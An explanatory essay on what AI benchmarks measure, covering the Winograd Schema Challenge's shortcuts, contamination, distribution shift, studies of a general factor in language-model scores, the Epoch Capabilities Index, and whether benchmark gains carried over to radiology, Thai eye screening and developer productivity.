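The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge tried to exclude shortcuts from the start. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how that attempt turned out. The test takes its name from a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" refers to the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators.

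Both sentences have the same grammar, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of why a council might refuse a permit. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs. He thought it would be harder to cheat on than Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

Levesque required that the two sentences differ in only a word or two and that people understand both immediately. He also ruled out pairs that a reader could solve by association. He excluded "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", for example, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

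The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue outside the special word, such as which noun is closer to the pronoun, points to the same answer in both sentences, so it is right for only one of them. A program that relies on such clues should therefore score about 50%, whereas people usually score above 90%.

Good pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour, and the commonly used set had only 273 sentences. Some colleagues had doubts about the project. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in 2011 that people would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the test.

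The Winograd Schema Challenge was held as a contest only once, in 2016, when the best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% on the challenge's 273 sentences with a version of BERT, and by November another team had reached 90.1%.

That team, led by Keisuke Sakaguchi, had fine-tuned its language model on WinoGrande, a much larger dataset. It had built WinoGrande because systems were getting close to human scores on the original without having common sense. Crowdworkers wrote about 44,000 sentences, each starting from a random topic to avoid repetition, and other workers checked them. The team then used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. If more than 75% of the classifiers solved a sentence, it probably contained a giveaway, and the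 team could discard it. After repeated rounds, 12,282 sentences remained.

Kocijan and colleagues found that WinoGrande still contained sentences a reader could solve by association. In one, Robert has anxiety, Justin has bipolar disorder, and the question is who had terrible nerves. They also found that 56% of the sentences left after filtering had lost their partners, so Levesque's paired design no longer protected them against this shortcut. The best score on WinoGrande soon rose from 79.1% to 91.2%, compared with 94% for people.

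The source of the high scores on the original schemas is unclear. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association, as when a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. But a system that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would average only about 57%. Contamination is a reasonable suspicion, since the sentences had been on the web for years. However, Sakaguchi's system also scored 85.6% on a GLUE task whose test questions came from an unpublished set of schemas. With so few questions, chance could easily explain the difference between that score and its 90.1% on the original schemas.

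Yanai Elazar and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2021 that much of the progress was only apparent. They blamed lenient scoring, leftover clues in the data and leakage from large training sets. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly. They studied systems trained on examples of the task, so their result may not apply to models without that training.

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the 2022 retrospective, had developed the challenge with Levesque, so their judgment of it carries some weight. They conclude that the schemas were easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that a machine would have to resolve pronouns the way people do. The schemas also covered little of what people know, with hardly anything on farming or knitting, and did not ask for explanations because nobody knew how to mark them.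 They now doubt that any collection of short questions of a single type could test common sense adequately.

The designers had said in advance that the test would measure understanding. They withdrew that claim after a machine passed, so sceptics of AI could be accused of shifting their standard, but the designers also had other reasons. Systems that chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for their choice, and language models made absurd mistakes on other tasks. These failures justified withdrawing the claim about the systems of the time, but they don't show whether later models have common sense.

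### Broad training and distribution shift

HANS and WinoGrande suggest that systems pick up a dataset's quirks when they train on thousands of its examples. If so, a system that learned from broader material should lose less accuracy when the data change.

A fair check has to allow for better systems scoring higher on both old and new images. Schmidt and his colleagues did this using the line that relates accuracy on the old ImageNet images to accuracy on the new ones. A system has "effective robustness" if it scores higher on the new images than the line predicts from its old score. They tested more than 200 models on more than 200 kinds of changed data, and most models had little or no effective robustness. Even techniques designed to make models robust seldom helped with natural changes. Some models trained on much more data showed modest effective robustness.

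CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a much clearer exception to the line relating models' scores on the old ImageNet test to their scores on the new photographs. It learned from 400 million images and their captions from the internet, and it can classify a photograph by choosing the category name that fits best, without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The largest version got 76.2% on the old test, the same as an ordinary network called ResNet-101. For that score, the line predicts 64.4% on the new photographs. ResNet-101 got 64.3% and CLIP got 70.1%. On sketches of the same objects, ResNet-101 got 25.2% and CLIP got 60.2%.

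CLIP still lost 6 points on the new photographs. Its result on sketches may also overstate how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of images, because its 400 million training images from the internet must include many sketches, which made the change smaller for CLIP than for ResNet-101. OpenAI's researchers also found that fitting CLIP to ImageNet's training photographs raised its ImageNet score by about 9 points but slightly lowered its average score on other versions of the task, so the gain was mostly specific to ImageNet.

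### The gains of 2012 to 2022

The progress on ImageNet holds up in these experiments. Between AlexNet and the best system in Recht's comparison, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old photographs and by 28.2 on the new ones. But the experiments undermine the claim that machines had matched people, because machines scored lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, while people's scores did not drop.

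The early language results are weaker evidence of progress. Models earned part of their scores on SNLI and MultiNLI by picking up on patterns in how crowdworkers wrote the examples, and the experiment with BERT shows that a rising score on MultiNLI could come from either a better grasp of grammar or a better use of word overlap. The systems did get better at answering questions collected in a certain way, but calling this "language understanding" went well beyond the evidence.

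It is harder to judge how much to discount the results of models such as GPT-3. They were given only a few examples of each task, so they had less opportunity to learn patterns specific to a dataset. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the 273 Winograd sentences, close to the 90.1% of the system that had trained on WinoGrande. But GPT-3's training data included a large part of the web, where those sentences had been available for years, so contamination was a much bigger problem than for models trained on narrower data.

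### Fresh and altered questions in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders rarely know what was in current models' training data. Deveci and Ataman write that it is "generally unknown" whether better models or contamination did more to saturate recent benchmarks. They point out that scores often drop when a new benchmark appears, even in a subject where models had been doing well. Contamination would cause such a drop, but designers also make new benchmarks harder on purpose, so the drop alone is weak evidence of contamination. Testing for contamination properly requires new questions as difficult as the old ones.

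One way to get new questions is to alter old ones. "GSM-Symbolic" (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) changed the names and numbers in problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy varied between versions and tended to be lower than on the originals, although a pupil who can do one version can do them all. A second experiment added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. Scores fell by up to 65%, much as they had on SQuAD eight years earlier. The models dated from 2024 or before, and the weaker ones had the largest losses, so the figure should not be applied to the models of 2026.

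Unpublished examinations are better still. The problems for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were secret until the contest, so contamination cannot explain how AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved enough of them to reach the gold-medal standard. It also cannot easily explain GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, because the organisers used private games. On SWE-bench Verified, however, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and nobody has established how well they would score on equally hard new ones.

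Keeping test questions secret does not prevent heavy practice on the same type of question. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that such practice produced some of the progress on ARC-AGI-2. Changing the format would expose this, but the new format may also be harder, so a lower score would be ambiguous in the way Deveci and Ataman describe.

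## Whether scores rise together because of a general ability

A shortcut or a leaked set of questions can explain a high score on one benchmark, but it is a poor explanation for high scores on dozens. Language models that do well at mathematics usually also do well at programming and at questions about history. Psychologists see a similar pattern in people's test scores and summarise it with a general factor. Several researchers have looked for such a factor in language models and found one, though it is harder to say whether that factor is an ability.

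### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose that five models take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| E | 70 | 90 | 60 |

The calculation starts with the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Mathematics correlates at 0.9 with both reading and programming, which correlate at 0.7 with each other. All three correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

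Next, the researcher rescales each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3, and then looks for the weighted sum of the three tests that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone could raise the variance. The best weights are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 for each of the other two. This weighted sum is the first principal component. Its variance is 2.67, so it accounts for 2.67/3, or 89%, of the variance in the table.

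A single number for each model is therefore nearly enough to reconstruct all its scores. Most of the remaining variance comes from differences between models' reading and programming scores. Model C, for instance, scores higher than Model D on programming but lower on reading.

The share needs comparing with what unrelated tests would produce. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share is

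(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

For three tests with no correlation at all, this comes to 33%, and for five tests it comes to 20%.

### The effect of release dates

Now suppose that model A came out in 2021, B in 2022, and so on up to E in 2025. Their developer has three teams that share nothing. One team buys mathematics problems to train on, another buys reading exercises, and a third buys computer code. Each team raises the score on its own test by about 10 points a year. The table and the 89% are the same as before, but the scores rise together because the three skills improved over the same years, not because of a general ability.

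One way to check for this is to subtract from each score the part that the release date predicts. Mathematics scores rose by exactly 10 points a year, so their remainder is zero. The remainders for reading and programming correlate at −0.58. The general factor has therefore disappeared, though with only five models the minus sign means little.

Subtracting the trend is a severe check, because it would also remove most of a general ability that had risen steadily from year to year. A factor that remains is therefore fairly good evidence that the test scores have more in common than rising over time. If no factor remains, the result is ambiguous, because either the scores shared only the trend or the subtraction removed a real general ability.

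Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark it tracks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. It warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover many years. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, whatever the test measures.

### A general factor in 591 models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, and near-copies get similar scores on everything, which would inflate the correlations between tests. The study therefore used only 591 reasonably distinct models, each with scores on 12 tests.

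Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

The choice of tests probably explains some of the general factor's strength. Nine of the 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, so they share a format and a source, and some sets of knowledge questions correlated at 0.99. Long tests are also less affected by chance than the short ones people take. On the shorter half of the tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The researchers had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that model did not fit the data, and they settled on another after trying several. The exact figure of 66% therefore deserves less confidence than the finding that a strong general factor exists.

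Ilić and Gignac call the common factor in models' scores "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence". They think it might instead reflect achievement, meaning skill acquired by training on similar material. A test of intelligence needs unfamiliar problems, and few may be unfamiliar to models trained on much of the web. Models also generalise inconsistently, and they make some mistakes that even people of low ability avoid. The 12 tests also included no spatial problems and no good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't settle the question, because achievement and intelligence would produce the same correlations.

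A general factor also does not measure how able the models are. Psychologists have found general factors in dogs and deer, so finding one in language models is evidence for general intelligence only in the statistical sense of the term, and does not show that the models are close to human level.

### Whether the factor has weakened

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the factor over time, using the scores of 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have scores, because early models never took the recent tests and companies no longer report many of the old ones. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA and the programming benchmark HumanEval). Among these 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

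When Krakauer subtracted the trend with release date, the first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. He also shuffled the scores on each benchmark 10,000 times to remove any real relationship between benchmarks. With 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share exceeded about 41% in only 5% of the shuffles. Release dates therefore made the factor look stronger than it was, but they don't fully explain it.

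He then divided the models into four periods and repeated the calculation for each, leaving out GPQA because few of the older models had scores on it.

| Period | Models with all four scores | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that all skills improved together at first because every company used the same method, training larger networks on more data. Companies then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering, and the skills stopped improving together.

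That may be right, but the samples are tiny. Three models differ along at most two dimensions, so the first component must account for at least half of the variance whatever their scores are. With four models it must account for at least a third, and replacing one of them could change the result a lot. Krakauer says he cannot confirm the apparent second dimension in the last period, because four models are too few for the shuffling test. In the two middle periods, where he could run the test, it supported only one dimension.

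Saturation may also explain the decline. If every recent model scores between 92% and 96% on two tests, the remaining differences are largely luck and errors in the answer key, and luck on one test doesn't predict luck on another. The correlation then falls even if the models are as general as before. Krakauer reports that the average score on his five core benchmarks rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third, so some of the decline may come from tests that had become too easy.

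He also argues that skills trade off against each other once the general factor is accounted for. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks turned negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24. But the arithmetic all but guarantees this result. Because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, removing the component leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. A model with an above-average remainder on one benchmark must have below-average remainders on others, which forces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The exceptions are more informative: MATH still correlated positively with GPQA, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which suggests that hard reasoning problems and routine step-by-step work draw on partly different skills.

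### Convergent and discriminant validity

If a single ability drives most scores, then a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark may measure nearly the same thing. Social scientists have two standard checks for this. Convergent validity means that measures of the same quantity agree closely, as two bathroom scales should about who is heaviest. Discriminant validity means that measures of different quantities agree less closely, as a scale and a tape measure should, because weight and height are related but distinct.

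*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. The researchers themselves ran 53 models on the benchmarks, using at most 1,000 questions from each, and grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure. They then dropped four that were saturated and four whose scores depended too much on the format of the answer, which left 48.

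The capability benchmarks passed the first check because benchmarks for the same ability ranked the models similarly. They mostly failed the second because, except for summarisation, benchmarks for different abilities often produced rankings that were just as similar.

Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict which were right, first giving each model one level of ability for both benchmarks and then a separate level for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that the prediction ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Using two levels raised that chance by only 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge. The gain was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so the reasoning tests differed from each other at least as much as from the knowledge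 tests.

The method can detect a difference when there is one. Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did better on the first kind tended to do worse on the second, and using two levels raised accuracy by 0.062.

Tests that fail to show discriminant validity may still measure different abilities. Reasoning and knowledge, for example, may be distinct abilities that happen to rise together in every model anyone has built. Similarly, if everyone in a room had the same build, ranking them by height and by weight would give the same order, even though height and weight are different quantities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the dominant general dimension before looking for narrower ones, and they suggest doing so in future work.

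Epoch AI found slightly more separation between categories on its own set of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This difference is noticeable but small compared with the overall correlation.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. Part of any general factor may therefore be skill at a certain kind of test. A benchmark can also measure something other than what its label suggests. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, with questions such as which of two people is strong, given only that both go to the gym. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may fail because it is prejudiced or because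 it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias.

These results are also relevant to Krakauer's decline. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, and their findings held for both groups. If skills had become much less correlated in late 2024, reasoning and knowledge should have been easier to distinguish among the later models. However, the sample ranges from very small to very large models, and differences that big could hide modest specialisation.

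### Four explanations of the correlations

Psychologists have had the same dispute for over a century. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that people's test scores correlate because of a single underlying intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. Benchmarks can share abilities in this way too. A word problem, a programming task and a science question all require a model to read English carefully and format its answer as instructed. A model that improves only at these two skills will score higher on all three tasks.

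The possible explanations for why language models' scores rise together are a shared ability, shared training data, model size, and developers working on every skill at once.

If a shared ability is the cause, improving it in one subject should help in others. The clearest evidence would come from training a model further on mathematics alone and testing whether it also got better at law. Correlations between finished models' scores can't replace this experiment, since those models differ in many ways at once.

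Shared data could produce the correlations without transfer between subjects. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text that contain mathematics, code and history together, so a developer who gathers more of the web gets more text on each subject. To test this explanation, researchers could hold a model's size fixed, remove most of one subject from its training data, and measure its score in that subject. If the score falls only a little, the model must be drawing on what it learned from the rest of the data.

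There is better evidence about model size. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so it accounts for less than a third of the variation. Most of the gain came as models grew to about 10 billion parameters. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out how much text a model trained on. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for scale. It proposes a statistical model in which size predicts several abilities and those abilities predict scores, allowing for error. With this model, the dominant factor disappeared from the results of a public leaderboard, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an earlier method based on scale.

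General ability may still be part of the explanation even if scores rise together because of scale. Larger models might do better at everything because size gives them a general ability, or only because it lets them hold more separate skills. Either would produce a factor that tracks size, so a statistical adjustment for size cannot distinguish between them.

The last explanation resembles the example of the three teams. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers fund work on every skill because customers want models that have them all.

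Epoch AI found some evidence that a model's abilities depend partly on where its developer invests, rather than on a single general ability. In its data the first component accounted for about half of the variance in scores, well below the 90% in Krakauer's five benchmarks. The methods differ, but a likely reason is that Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include tests of vision and computer use. A weaker second component was associated with skill at long tasks that require tools, and with poor results in vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places on this component, so it was nicknamed after them. Anthropic had concentrated on programming work that requires these skills and invested less in mathematics, where its models were not exceptional. If one ability determined all the scores, the investment in programming should have improved mathematics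 too. Epoch calls this evidence weak because the second component was only on the border of statistical significance.

Epoch suggests that a more decisive test would be to find an unusual benchmark that isn't in any model's training data and check whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. Finding one is difficult because outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on. Researchers may also be more likely to notice an unusual benchmark if the best models do badly on it, which would bias the result.

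Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran something fairly close to this test. They found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten ordinary benchmarks, then gave ten leading models versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. Results on the three tests correlated positively with results on ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect if both depended on a shared ability.

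But the same models had odd gaps. When people could see a full record of their earlier moves, they scored about 0.98 out of 1 on the search for tokens, and the format made no significant difference to their scores. Given the same record, GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one version that used images and 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words that contained no new information. Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the original tests are famous enough that descriptions of them are surely in the training data. Still, the result shows how models can share a general factor and all be weak at something people find easy. A factor reflects differences between models, so it doesn't capture a weakness they all share.

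The studies make it unlikely that release dates alone produce the general factor. They are much weaker evidence on whether the factor reflects a shared ability rather than shared data or developers' decision to improve everything, because testing that would require changing one of these while holding the others fixed.

### Why the argument hardly applies before 2020

Correlating ImageNet scores with SQuAD scores requires systems that were tested on both. The record-setting systems of 2012 to 2019 were specialized, and most had scores on only one or two benchmarks, so their scores overlap too little to calculate a general factor.

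Some tables from the period have fewer gaps. Researchers reported results for the same agent design on 57 Atari games and for the same pre-trained language model on the nine tasks in GLUE. But each row combines the scores of separate specialized systems, one for each task. A general factor would therefore show that some training methods work better across tasks, not that any one system had a general ability.

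There is little data even for the first general language models. Krakauer's table starts with GPT-2 in February 2019, but only three of the models released before March 2023 have scores on all four benchmarks. Rising scores can therefore be evidence of a general factor only after single models began to attempt many tasks, and most of that evidence comes from after 2022.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

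Saturation makes it hard to compare models across generations, because old models score close to zero on new tests and new models score close to the maximum on old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this problem by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it.

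The method resembles item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of test questions and the ability of the people who answer them at the same time. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark roughly as if it were a single question. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. As capability rises further, the score climbs toward 100% and flattens out, which is how the formula represents saturation. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so Epoch AI expects such benchmarks to saturate quickly.

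Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. If a model scores 88% on the easy test, its capability is about 2. If it also scores 12% on the hard test, that test's difficulty is about 4. An old model that scored 50% on the easy test then has a capability of 0, and a recent model that scored 73% on the hard test has a capability of about 5. The researcher can therefore compare the old and recent models even though they were never given the same test.

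A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those provide few links between benchmarks. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would change none of the predicted scores, so they had to fix the scale themselves by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The original GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The published index uses the same method on a scale with larger numbers, and by June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks.

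Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, researchers can tell that a test is difficult but not how difficult. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

This method works only if one number can describe a model's capability. In the example, the link between the tests is sound only if they measure the same thing. If the easy test measured common sense and the hard one mathematics, the first model's 12% might mean that the hard test was difficult, or only that this model was bad at mathematics. The scale would then combine two different quantities. The formula's output wouldn't reveal this problem, because the formula gives every model one number whether or not one number is enough.

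Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they adopted it to see whether the simplest approach would be useful. The formula fits fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The estimated capabilities also agree closely with METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete, though some agreement was to be expected because both measures rise with release date.

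The formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Epoch now also publishes separate versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics, which would be of little use if a single score fully described a model.

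## Whether benchmark gains carry over to new tasks and real use

Scores on many benchmarks can rise together without helping anyone outside the benchmarks. Gains can carry over to other tasks, as when a network that recognises dog breeds also turns out to be good at recognising diseased leaves, or to real use, as when farmers who photograph their leaves lose less of their crop. A network might diagnose every leaf correctly and still not help farmers who have no phones or can't afford the treatment. That would be a real failure, but it would not count against the network's intelligence.

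### Better ImageNet networks on other photographs

Few people need to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. People usually take a network already trained on ImageNet and adapt it to their own task. Researchers had long assumed that networks with higher ImageNet scores would be better starting points. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested this with 16 networks and 12 other datasets, including photographs of food, birds, cars, aircraft and flowers.

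| How the team used each network | Correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and on the new tasks |
|---|---|
| Kept it unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the features it extracts | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned the whole network on the new images | 0.96 |
| Trained the same design from scratch on the new images alone | 0.55 |

The first two correlations are nearly perfect, partly because the team averaged each network's results over the 12 datasets, which hides cases where a good network did badly on one dataset. Better designs helped less reliably when the networks weren't trained on ImageNet. The correlation was then 0.86 on the larger datasets but 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images.

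The 0.99 correlation also depended on training all the networks in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used networks that other researchers had published, the correlation for unchanged networks was low and not statistically significant. Several popular training techniques changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but made the features much worse for other tasks, by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. A developer seeking a small gain on ImageNet could therefore make a network less useful for other tasks.

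### Images from outside the web

Like ImageNet, all 12 datasets consisted of images taken from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt instead fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets that specialists had collected for a practical purpose. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%. The table shows how much each task's score (from 0 to 100) rose for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy among networks above 70%.

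| Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Naming animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.11 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava plants | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 |

At a slope of 0.01, a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of a tenth of a point at grading eye disease. The relationship was much stronger when the team included older and weaker networks such as AlexNet. Early progress on ImageNet therefore carried over to these tasks, but most of the progress after VGG, a 2014 design, did not.

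A flat line can also mean that the new task was too easy. That explains the flat line for the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%, but not the one for the eye photographs, where higher scores were possible. The winners of a public contest on that dataset reached 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect. The best single networks that Fang and colleagues entered reached 0.896, even with extra training data, and a deeper version of one of them did slightly worse. Randomly altering the colours and geometry of the training photographs raised the score by about 0.03, more than any newer design did.

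The two studies differ mainly in where the images came from. Fang and colleagues repeated the earlier test on CIFAR-10 with their own set-up and again found a strong correlation, so their method doesn't explain the different results. Neither does the number of categories or the amount of training data. Fang and colleagues suggest that a big network trained on enough of the web will have seen something like almost any web photograph, but perhaps nothing like a photograph of a retina. They call this a conjecture, and the microscope images don't fit it well, since they look nothing like ImageNet yet benefited most.

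Skill did carry over between the practical tasks. On every task except the satellite images, a network's average score on the other practical tasks helped to predict its result, even after the team accounted for ImageNet accuracy. Some networks therefore had strengths that helped on several tasks but that ImageNet did not measure. But each network needed thousands of labelled examples of every new task, so these results are better evidence that the methods were general than that the networks were.

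### The prediction about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten, according to Inside Story, an Australian magazine.

Ten years later, radiologists are doing well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

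The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction about performance from his advice to stop training people. The advice was clearly bad, because an ageing population needs more scans and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that there are too few radiologists to meet the demand. But salaries and job numbers can't show whether software reads scans better than a radiologist. Hospitals might still need radiologists because the software makes mistakes, because it can't do the rest of the job, or because there are many more scans.

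Hinton now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to The Decoder. AI does help with parts of a radiologist's job. A Mayo Clinic radiologist helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

Hinton mistakenly inferred competence at a job from skill at one of its tasks. Besides reading scans, a radiologist advises other doctors and decides what to do about an unclear result. Software that can't do these things lacks breadth, which is relevant to general intelligence in a way that a hospital's slowness to buy or install the software is not.

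### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows how the two kinds of cause can occur together. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

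*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) made its comparison on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme. A clinic can't choose its images this way. If a system could grade the photographs of only 80 in every 100 patients, and was right about 95% of those, it would score 95% on a test of gradable images, but only 76 of every 100 patients would get a correct result.

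Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. First assessments had also been uneven before the clinics used the system, because nurses made them themselves and varied in how well they could read the photographs.

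If a specialist can grade a dim photograph and the system can't, the model has a weakness that its test didn't cover, much like the weakness of ImageNet systems under distribution shift. If the specialist can't grade it either, the problem is the camera or the lighting rather than the model. If the system grades the photograph correctly but the patient can't travel to a hospital for treatment, the model isn't at fault.

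A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, suggests that the model's accuracy itself carried over fairly well. It followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave results on the spot and was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study doesn't show how the system would do unsupervised. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients to specialists, some of them because their photographs were too poor to grade.

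### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. To test whether AI also helped programmers work faster, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Philipp Dubach points out that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

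METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though both results are consistent with no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warn that these figures are unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The study therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true gain was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

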